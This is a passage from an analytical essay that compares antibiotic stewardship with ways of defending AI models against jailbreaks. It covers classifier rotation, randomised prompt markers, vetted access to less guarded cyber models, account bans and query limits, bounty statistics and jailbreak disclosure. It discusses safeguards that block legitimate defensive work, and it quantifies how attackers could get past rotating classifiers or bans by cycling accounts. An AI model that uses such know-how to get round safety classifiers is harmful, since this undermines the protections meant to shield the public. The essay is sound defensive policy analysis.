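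The later *FlexLLM* study by Chen and colleagues is a better test of randomness. It randomly varied the settings that control how a model picks its next word, as well as the wording of the model's standing instructions. Across five small open-weight models, the largest fall in attack success was from 74% to 0%. But the attackers had written all their prompts beforehand and had no access to the target, so they couldn't retry until they met a favourable setting. (As printed, the procedure also favours settings that produced fewer refusals, which looks like a mistake in the write-up.)

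*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposed separating a user's text from the agent's instructions with randomly chosen markers, so that attackers couldn't predict the layout. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, point out that if the markers come from a fixed pool, an attacker who learns one can reuse it.

Creating new markers for every request cut the success of one attack from 88% to 38%. Another attack exposed a marker 46.7% of the time when the markers came from a fixed pool, but never when they were new. Four classifiers used in rotation are also a fixed pool, and what an attacker learns about one stays useful. Retraining is closer to creating new markers.

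### When random choice would help

Suppose a developer picks one of four classifiers at random for each request, and an attacker has a jailbreak that beats only one of them. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, so an attacker who can retry freely needs four attempts on average, which is little obstacle.

If the developer bans the account after two failures, the chance of getting an answer before the ban is

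1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, or about 44%.

Someone who can easily open new accounts would still have an 82% chance of succeeding within three accounts. Rotation therefore works only if failures set the attacker back.

It helps much more when the attacker needs many answers. If a task requires ten, the attacker has to succeed ten times before failing twice. The chance of that is

(1/4)¹⁰ × (1 + 10 × 3/4),

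or about one in 120,000. With free retries, the same attacker would need only about 40 attempts. The developer would also have to choose a new classifier for every request. If it chose one for each account, a quarter of accounts would always get the vulnerable classifier, and an attacker with one of those could get all ten answers.

A ban after two failures would wrongly exclude some ordinary users. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 9% chance of at least two false alarms. A developer would probably have to allow more failures or review each case, and either would give attackers more attempts.

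Random choice also has mixed effects on the search for a jailbreak. When a prompt fails, an attacker can't easily tell whether it was bad or just met a different classifier. But an attacker who can retry needs to beat only the weakest of the four, and one jailbreak may beat several of them. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) found that prompts developed against a language model could also get past four common safety classifiers, so switching classifiers may not force attackers to start again.

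A developer with four classifiers could instead run all of them on every request. A jailbreak that beats only one would then never get through, whereas it would get through a quarter of the time if the developer picked one classifier at random for each request. Combination had a similar advantage over mixing in most of the simulated hospitals. But running all four classifiers takes four times as much computing as running one, and if each blocks a different 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block 0.4%.

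## What happened to resistance when antibiotic use was cut

Doctors can also use antibiotics less, instead of combining or rotating them. Stewardship programmes reserve antibiotics for the patients who need them most, partly to keep the drugs effective. Several countries have sharply cut the use of one drug. Resistance then fell a great deal in some cases and not at all in others.

### Four large cuts

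| Drug and place | Cut in use | Time between measurements | Change in resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphonamides, Britain | 98% | Eight years | From 39.7% to 46.0% of *E. coli* at a London hospital |
| Trimethoprim, Kronoberg County, Sweden | 85% | Two years | Almost none in *E. coli* |
| Macrolides, Finland | 43% | Four years | From 16.5% to 8.6% of group A streptococci |
| Colistin, Chinese farms | 91% (production) | About two years | From 34.0% to 5.1% of samples from pigs |

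British doctors wrote 320,000 sulphonamide prescriptions in 1991 and 7,000 in 1999. They had largely given up the drugs because of rashes and because trimethoprim seemed to work as well, according to *Antibiotic Resistance* (2001), a medical commentary. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (Enne, 2001) compared about 360 bacterial samples from one hospital in each of those two years. The 95% confidence interval for the change in resistance runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 13.3, so resistance there is unlikely to have fallen much. It was still high in 2004, according to *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026), a review of attempts to reduce resistance.

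The Swedish case was a planned experiment in which doctors in Kronoberg largely replaced trimethoprim, a common treatment for urinary infections, with other drugs from October 2004 to September 2006. Pennings reports that resistance fell slightly in Kronoberg and rose slightly in a neighbouring county that made no such cut. *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy* reports a slight rise in Kronoberg instead. Either way, the effect was very small, and *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* notes that a statistical analysis found no significant break in the trend.

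Finland had more success with a smaller cut. Resistance to erythromycin was rising, so new national guidelines recommended prescribing fewer macrolides, the group of drugs that includes it. *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics* (Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997) covers more than 39,000 samples of group A streptococcus, a common cause of sore throats. Use fell within a year, from 2.40 to 1.38 daily doses per 1,000 people, but resistance took until 1996 to halve. The same review of gram-negative bacteria cites a proposed rule that reversing resistance requires cutting prescriptions by at least 50%. Finland's result doesn't fit that rule, because use fell by less than half.

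Chinese farmers used colistin to make animals grow faster until the government banned that use in April 2017. Doctors need colistin as a last resort against bacteria that resist most other drugs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in colistin resistance and mcr-1 abundance in Escherichia coli*, found that colistin resistance in *E. coli* from chickens fell from 18.1% to 5.0% after the ban. The share of healthy people carrying *E. coli* with mcr-1, the main colistin resistance gene, fell from 14.3% to 6.3% between 2016 and 2019.

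The ban had less effect on infections in hospital patients. Resistant bacteria caused 1.7% of *E. coli* infections in Chinese hospitals before the ban and 1.3% afterwards. *Dynamics of mcr-1 prevalence and mcr-1-positive Escherichia coli*, by Shen, Zhong and colleagues, reports that the strains infecting patients were genetically more distinct and seemed less affected by the ban.

Denmark had a similar result after it banned avoparcin, another farm antibiotic, in 1995. In one species of chicken gut bacteria, resistance fell from about 75% to 20% in two years and later settled below 5%. Resistance may have fallen so fast partly because a farm ban removes most of the drug at once and farmers replace their animals quickly.

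### How much resistance costs the bacteria

The size of the fitness cost probably explains much of the difference between these cases. Even within malaria, a parasitic disease, resistance has reversed at very different speeds. After Vietnam replaced piperaquine as its first-choice drug in 2020, resistance to it dropped from above 80% to nearly zero in a year and a half. Resistance to chloroquine, which Malawi abandoned in 1993, took ten years or more to disappear. Pennings thinks piperaquine resistance probably has a higher fitness cost for the parasite.

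Trimethoprim resistance seems to put *E. coli* at very little disadvantage. If the bacteria divide about every 12 hours, they go through about 1,460 generations in two years. A net disadvantage of only 0.1% per generation would have cut the odds of resistance in Kronoberg by more than three quarters over that time. The real disadvantage must have been much smaller, though the remaining 15% of prescriptions would have offset some of it.

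Bacteria can also reduce the disadvantage of being resistant through later mutations, which biologists call compensatory. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* describes a classic experiment in which Schrag and Perrot grew streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* without the drug. The bacteria acquired other mutations that made up for the disadvantage and stayed resistant, although the researchers had expected them to lose their resistance.

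Something similar may have slowed the decline of colistin resistance in China. The gene mcr-1 can slow the growth of *E. coli* by as much as 30%. Resistance in pigs fell from 34.0% to 5.1% in about two years, but a 30% disadvantage would have caused that drop within about a week. If the bacteria went through 1,000 generations in those two years, the disadvantage was only about 0.2% per generation.

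In *Regulatory fine-tuning of mcr-1 increases bacterial fitness and stabilises antibiotic resistance*, Ogunlana, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for mutations that could explain the gap. They tested eight natural variants of the DNA that controls how much protein the bacterium makes from mcr-1. Seven let the bacteria grow faster without colistin than the original version did, and none made them clearly easier for colistin to kill. On pig farms, mcr-1 persisted better after the ban when it had such variants.

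This doesn't prove that the mutations caused the slow decline, because farms still used some colistin and the gene can spread between bacteria on plasmids. Ogunlana and colleagues also note that researchers often see compensatory mutations preserve resistance in the laboratory, but had found few direct examples in bacteria that infect patients, outside tuberculosis.

A different resistance gene can also spread despite a ban. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness costs of mobilised colistin resistance gene 3 (mcr-3)*, found that mcr-3, another colistin resistance gene, barely reduced the fitness of *E. coli*. Among 1,494 samples from pigs and farm workers in eight Chinese provinces, the share containing mcr-3 rose from 0.79% in 2016 to 5.87% in 2019, even though the ban came in the middle of that period. The ban therefore worked against the gene that made bacteria less fit but didn't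 stop mcr-3 from spreading.

### Genes that travel together

Using one drug can maintain resistance to another if bacteria carry both resistance genes on the same plasmid. Enne considers this the main reason sulphonamide resistance persisted in Britain. One sulphonamide resistance gene, sul2, rose from 26.7% to 36.5% of samples while sulphonamide prescriptions fell sharply. The gene was on large plasmids, at least some of which carried resistance to several other drugs and could move between bacteria.

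A little use of another drug is enough to maintain resistance in this way. Suppose a plasmid reduces a bacterium's fitness by 0.1% per generation but gives it a 10% advantage whenever ampicillin is present. If the bacteria encounter ampicillin in only 1% of generations, the average benefit is 0.01 × 10% = 0.1%, which offsets the reduction. Farmers may have helped maintain resistance more directly, since Britain still used about 80 tons of sulphonamides a year in animals.

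Linked resistance was also common in Kronoberg. Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues (2010), in *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae*, found that 78% of the trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* also resisted ampicillin and 26% resisted nalidixic acid, a quinolone. Some patients who would have received trimethoprim got ciprofloxacin, also a quinolone, so the replacement may have favoured some of the same bacteria.

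But linked genes can't be the whole explanation. *Antibiotic Resistance and Population Dynamics of Escherichia coli*, a thesis on the Kronoberg experiment, reports no corresponding decrease even among bacteria that resisted only trimethoprim. The low fitness cost helps explain why, since those bacteria had no other known resistance to protect them.

In Finland, the macrolide policy seemed to work, but trimethoprim resistance in *E. coli* from urinary infections kept rising after doctors stopped relying on the drug. *Regional Dissemination of a Trimethoprim-Resistance Gene Cassette via a Successful Transposable Element* reports that the resistance gene was on a transposon, a piece of DNA that can move between plasmids and the chromosome.

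### Fewer resistant infections or a smaller resistant share

Studies of hospital stewardship measure either the number of resistant infections or the share of bacteria that are resistant, and one can change without the other. Suppose a hospital has 200 infections a year and half of them are resistant. If better handwashing prevents half of the infections of each kind, resistant infections fall from 100 to 50, but the resistant share is still one half. Fewer patients get ill, but an antibiotic is as likely to fail as before in those who do.

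In a 2017 meta-analysis, Baur and colleagues pooled studies of antibiotic stewardship to see how many patients were infected with resistant bacteria or carried them without being ill. Pennings writes that many of the studies found fewer resistant infections, sometimes far fewer, but that most don't show whether the share of infections that were resistant changed. The findings are good for patients, but they aren't evidence that resistance reversed.

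The same limit applies to a programme that taught primary-care doctors about antibiotics in individual interviews. AMR Insights' *Long-term impact of an educational antimicrobial stewardship programme in primary care* reports a sustained fall in infections with *E. coli* that make enzymes against many penicillins and cephalosporins. The fall was in the number of these infections, which could drop even if the resistant share of *E. coli* infections did not.

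Schuts and colleagues conducted another meta-analysis to test whether resistance itself fell when hospitals prescribed less. They found evidence that it did for fluoroquinolones, a group of quinolones, and for piperacillin-tazobactam, in a group of hospital bacteria that includes *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They found no evidence of an effect from using fewer carbapenems or newer cephalosporins. Pennings cautions that there were few studies and some were too small to detect much. Some hospitals hadn't managed to reduce their use of the drug, so they couldn't test whether a reduction works.

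A larger study covers the hospitals and clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs from 2007 to 2022. Fluoroquinolone prescriptions fell by more than 80%, and resistance to these drugs fell in most of the species surveyed. Over the same period, the hospitals also improved hand hygiene and isolated infected patients more carefully. The share of *Staphylococcus aureus* that was methicillin-resistant (MRSA) fell from 57.7% to 44.6% between 2007 and 2019, which Pennings attributes to infection control. If those MRSA strains also resisted fluoroquinolones, better infection control would account for part of the fall in fluoroquinolone resistance.

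Treating people more thoroughly can sometimes reduce resistance. In New York City in the early 1990s, nearly 20% of tuberculosis cases were multidrug-resistant. The city had staff watch more than 1,200 patients take their medicine in 1994, up from fewer than 50 in 1983, and improved infection control in hospitals, shelters and the main jail. Cases fell overall, and resistant cases fell faster, so their share of the total also fell.

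### What before-and-after studies can show

Most of these studies, like most of the cycling studies, compare a place before and after a change, so they can't show how much resistance would have fallen anyway. In China, resistance in pigs was already dropping between 2015 and 2016, before the ban, and nobody knows why. The size and speed of the later fall still make the ban the most likely main cause, especially since resistance also fell in chickens and people.

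The Finnish result is less certain. *Decline in macrolide resistance rates among Streptococcus pyogenes causing pharyngitis in children* reports that resistance in the same bacterium also fell in Italy, where macrolide use had stayed about the same. In Slovenia, resistance rose even though use had fallen. Strains of this bacterium also become more or less common for reasons other than antibiotic use, and Finland applied its policy to the whole country, so there was no region without it to compare against.

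The British data have no comparison group, but they still show that a 98% cut in prescriptions doesn't guarantee lower resistance within several years. They can't show that the cut was useless, because resistance might have risen even further without it. Comparing Kronoberg with a neighbouring county partly solves this problem, although people carry bacteria across county borders and one pair of counties is a small sample.

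Pennings compared quinolone use and resistance in *E. coli* across European countries between 2011 and 2021. Resistance fell in 15 countries that reduced prescriptions and rose in three that increased them. Sweden was the only exception, with somewhat lower use and higher resistance. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, though the same countries may also have made other changes, such as improving hygiene.

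The published cases probably make reversing resistance look easier than it is. Pennings deliberately collected successes and warns that researchers may not publish failures, or even notice them.

### Slowing resistance and reversing it

The cuts in Britain, Sweden, Finland and China all began after resistance had become common, at least in the bacteria that researchers were tracking, so they test whether using a drug less can reverse resistance. Slowing resistance by using a drug sparingly from the start is a different policy, and it doesn't depend on a fitness cost.

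In the earlier worked example, resistance took 138 generations to reach half the population. If halving the use of the drug also halves the advantage of resistant bacteria, the same rise takes 276 generations. If resistance does not harm the bacteria, a complete ban imposed after that point removes their advantage but leaves half the population resistant. A saved jailbreak similarly remains after access is restricted, so limits on access to AI models should do more good before attackers find one than afterwards.

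Even a late cut in antibiotic use that works has to be sustained to keep resistance down. Israel restricted quinolones in 2001 to save them for possible anthrax attacks, and use fell by half. Resistance in *E. coli* dropped from 12% to 9%, but neither reduction lasted long.

The evidence for early restriction is less direct. Enne describes a clear link between heavy antibiotic use in a population and frequent resistance. In Finland, trimethoprim resistance in urinary *E. coli* rose from about 10% to 40% between 1978 and 1984, when doctors were using the drug heavily. Neither shows how much longer the drug would have lasted if doctors had used less. To measure that, a trial would have to start while resistance was still rare and follow similar regions with different levels of use, probably for many years.

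Linked genes could also undermine early restriction. If a new resistance gene ends up on a plasmid that already carries resistance to other antibiotics, the use of those antibiotics can spread it, however carefully doctors use the drug it protects against. Hospitals would then have to restrict the other antibiotics too, including some that their patients need every day.

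## Limiting attackers' access to AI models

AI companies have begun restricting who can use their most capable models, much as stewardship programmes restrict who receives an antibiotic. The main example is Anthropic, which let anyone use Fable 5 but let only vetted organisations use Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

### Who gets the less guarded models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that protect important software. By early June it had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that Anthropic gives priority to infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

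In October Anthropic opened access much further. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers for security workers, all of which include Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | People covered | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
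| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals have to show a passport or other photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access need background checks and evidence of their work, such as testers' professional certificates or a redacted test report. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

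Applicants must also secure their accounts, for example by replacing, at least every seven days, the keys that give software access to the model. Otherwise, an attacker could steal a vetted user's key and use the less guarded model without a jailbreak. Anthropic still prohibits some uses, including extortion, in every tier. It also keeps the biology safeguards on and can withdraw access at any time.

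An individual researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now apply to use a class of model that only a few hundred organisations could use in June, but this access comes with safeguards set for defensive work.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a similar programme with two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's own refusal training remains. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. In OpenAI's tests on advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

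Refusals hardly protect against this kind of misuse by people with Red access. The protection comes from choosing whom to approve and watching what they do. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal attestations. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in.

A company can also let people benefit from a model without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because they can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code, but the customer sees only the findings and suggested repairs.

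### What the split does and doesn't limit

Splitting Mythos from Fable limits who can get dangerous help without a jailbreak. But anyone can still look for a jailbreak by sending requests to Fable, and an attacker who gets past Fable's classifiers reaches the same model that Mythos users do.

Vetting may indirectly reduce the number of attempts to get round the classifiers, because penetration testers who can get official access have less reason to try. It also lets real professionals prove who they are, so a model can give much less weight to unverified claims of permission, which are the usual method in the Talos logs.

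### Ordinary use doesn't breed jailbreaks

Every patient who takes an antibiotic adds to selection for resistance, even when the prescription is correct. The drug also reaches harmless bacteria in the patient's body, and the resistant ones survive and can pass on their genes. By contrast, someone who asks an AI model to plan a holiday does nothing to help attackers, because jailbreaks come from people probing the safeguards.

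Cutting total use, as Britain did with sulphonamides, should therefore do little to protect AI safeguards. Limiting the number of attempts attackers can make, including failed ones, should help much more, because attackers learn from failures.

Anthropic's bounties give a rough idea of the numbers. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 queries in the first classifier design, and about one per 113,000 in each of the next two. (The rate for the final design was one per 198,000, but that rests on a single finding.)

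Suppose attackers find one vulnerability per 100,000 queries on average, and each query has the same chance. The chance of finding at least one in N queries is then about

1 − e^(−N/100,000)

Halving the attackers' queries from 100,000 to 50,000 would lower their chance of finding a vulnerability from 63% to 39%, but the same cut in ordinary use would not change it. If ordinary requests were as likely to uncover vulnerabilities as attackers' queries, ten million requests a day would turn up about 100 vulnerabilities a day.

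Ordinary users might still weaken safeguards if a classifier blocks too many harmless requests. They may reword a blocked request until it gets through, then share the trick online, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Real attackers may need many more or far fewer queries than bounty participants did. Participants in the later bounties had practice questions and grading criteria, which made their search easier. But a high-risk finding had to yield answers to more than five of eight questions, while a real attacker may need only one answer. An attacker can also skip the search by copying someone else's jailbreak.

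Attackers also differ in skill. Only four of the 339 participants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge got answers to all eight questions, so stopping a few skilled people could do more than reducing everyone's attempts equally. Automated attackers make the averages even less reliable because they can send far more queries than a person and adjust after each one.

### Bans, query limits and stored traffic

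Banning accounts makes it harder for attackers to keep trying. Suppose a developer bans each account after 100 suspicious queries, and an attacker needs 100,000 such queries on average to find one that works. The attacker would go through about 1,000 accounts for each success. That would cost $1,000 if a new account costs $1, or $100,000 if identity checks raise the price to $100.

The price of a new account is therefore crucial, especially since Google has already seen attackers cycle through accounts automatically. The calculation also holds only if the developer notices the attempts, and an attacker whose queries look harmless may never reach the limit.

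Query limits don't depend on spotting suspicious requests, but they also restrict honest users. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, an attacker would need 100 days to send 100,000 queries from one account, but only one day using 100 accounts. A programmer whose coding agent sends thousands of requests would hit the limit before an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts.

Fable 5 shows users a notice whenever a classifier sends their request to the weaker model. Honest users need to know this, but attackers can also see from the notice at once that an attempt has failed, so limiting their number of attempts matters more.

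Developers can also look back at old traffic. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default, so if staff discover a jailbreak, they can search for other people who used it. Anthropic says it needs these records to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It promises not to train models on them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

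Storing records for thirty days may not be long enough if attackers save their best jailbreaks. If someone finds one in January and first uses it in March, the records of the search will probably be gone. Some business customers are also exempt from storage. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own systems.

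### Defenders who can't get in

Access limits also keep out people with good reasons to use the models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

In an angry blog post, *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the software engineer techtipsy describes how Claude found a security problem in the engineer's own product, but the safeguards then interrupted the work of fixing it. The engineer objected to showing a passport, waiting for approval and giving up a data retention exemption, and pointed out that criminals don't apply for approval either. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model.

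The main objection is a good one. If an open-weight model could do the whole job, blocking that job on Claude gave no protection from attackers and wasted an honest user's time. Blocking makes more sense for work that only the most capable models can do. Some of the other complaints are weaker, since Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and organisations that already have a retention exemption can keep it for internal work.

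Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed research on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and write a test to confirm the repair. She said a classifier that blocks the test because it resembles an exploit interrupts ordinary defensive work.

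Vetting also gives AI companies a lot of power over the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and Axios says those with access might build products that others can't match. The companies that decide who gets access also make money from selling it, so they have a conflict of interest even if they choose carefully.

Identity checks carry a privacy risk. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a contractor, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies and may use them only to verify people and improve fraud prevention. Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data can include measurements of a person's face. If those measurements are stolen, the person can't change them as they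 could a password. Identity checks would still have helped during the June recall, when Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered.

Limiting attackers' access may also leave developers with fewer attacks to learn from. Sangfor's classifier and SED's self-written rules both improved by learning from attacks that got through. If bans and identity checks drive attackers elsewhere, the developer can't learn from their attacks and may not see a new method until it is fully developed. Banning an attacker immediately also prevents the developer from seeing what that person would have tried next. Bounties can replace some of the missing data.

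### Secrecy and disclosure

In September 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute suggested adapting the methods software companies use to handle security flaws. The AI Security Institute's proposal, *From bugs to bypasses*, covers what Professional Security calls Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. Professional Security reports that the advice draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

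The two bodies hoped such programmes would keep safeguards working after release and encourage responsible reporting. They also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work and that developers need good basic security first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A company that can't repair its safeguards promptly gains little from learning of more ways round them.

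Nearly a year later, reporting was still difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's maker about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

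OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has fixed, unless it consents. Such agreements keep dangerous prompts from spreading, but they can stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. They also leave the public dependent on what developers choose to reveal.

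Anthropic's reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which opened after the June recall, is much less restrictive. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, so someone with a valuable jailbreak might prefer to sell it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and set a deadline after which researchers could publish. Security researchers have reported software flaws through such a body since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both writers have first-hand experience of the problem and a stake in how companies treat outside testers.

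Publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing most software flaws. A software update usually removes the flaw, but a classifier trained on one jailbreak may miss an altered version. Shen's team found that altering a known prompt could make it much more effective. A published prompt could therefore help attackers even after the developer has blocked it. It seems best to tell developers everything quickly, and to tell the public how serious the jailbreak was and how long the fix took, without publishing the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also accept keeping full prompts secret.

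### Models that no access rule reaches

Banning users, checking identities and storing traffic only work when the developer runs the model. Attackers can run an open-weight model privately, and people circulate versions with the refusal training removed.

The safeguards that come with these models can be very weak. FAR.AI's testers, for example, got past those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time. Even strong safeguards would be less effective on these models, because the developer can't ban an attacker who repeatedly tries and fails to get past them.

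Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put the gap at four to eight months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them catching up within a few months. US government testers found DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

Attackers can practise on an open-weight model as much as they like without a developer monitoring them or banning their accounts. It isn't clear how much this practice helps them against closed models. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* showed that a prompt can sometimes get past a defence it wasn't written for. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

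The best-defended models resist such techniques better. One of Anthropic's outside testers tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 with single harmful cybersecurity requests, and none worked. Attackers also can't download Fable's classifiers to practise on. Methods developed on open-weight models probably work best on closed models with weak safeguards. To get past the strongest safeguards, attackers still have to do much of their searching where the developer can see it.

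### Why a delay can still be worth having

If open-weight models catch up within months, restricting access to closed ones can only delay attackers from getting a dangerous ability. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this delay is still valuable. She calls it an adaptation buffer, a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

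Toner notes that although training the best AI model gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. Toner therefore expects any attempt to keep dangerous AI from spreading indefinitely to become both more invasive and less effective.

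If open-weight models trail by four to eight months in cybersecurity, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. Defenders first received Mythos Preview in April, so they would have had four to eight months to find and repair flaws before attackers could run an equally capable model without safeguards.

Vetted access lets defenders use a model before attackers can get a comparable one. A two-week wait for approval takes up about 6% of an eight-month head start and 12% of a four-month one. If the vetting keeps out a hospital's security team but an attacker can download a comparable model half a year later, the hospital has gained little from the delay in the attacker's access.

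Companies and governments also have to act on what they learn. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the people who run critical infrastructure and building better defensive tools. For biology, suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. A programmer can sometimes repair a software flaw in a day, but developing a new vaccine takes far longer, so delaying attackers' access by a few months probably improves protection more in cybersecurity than in biology.

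Toner doesn't claim the buffer will always be long enough. Infrastructure operators may adapt too slowly, or several dangers may arrive at once. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no warning period.
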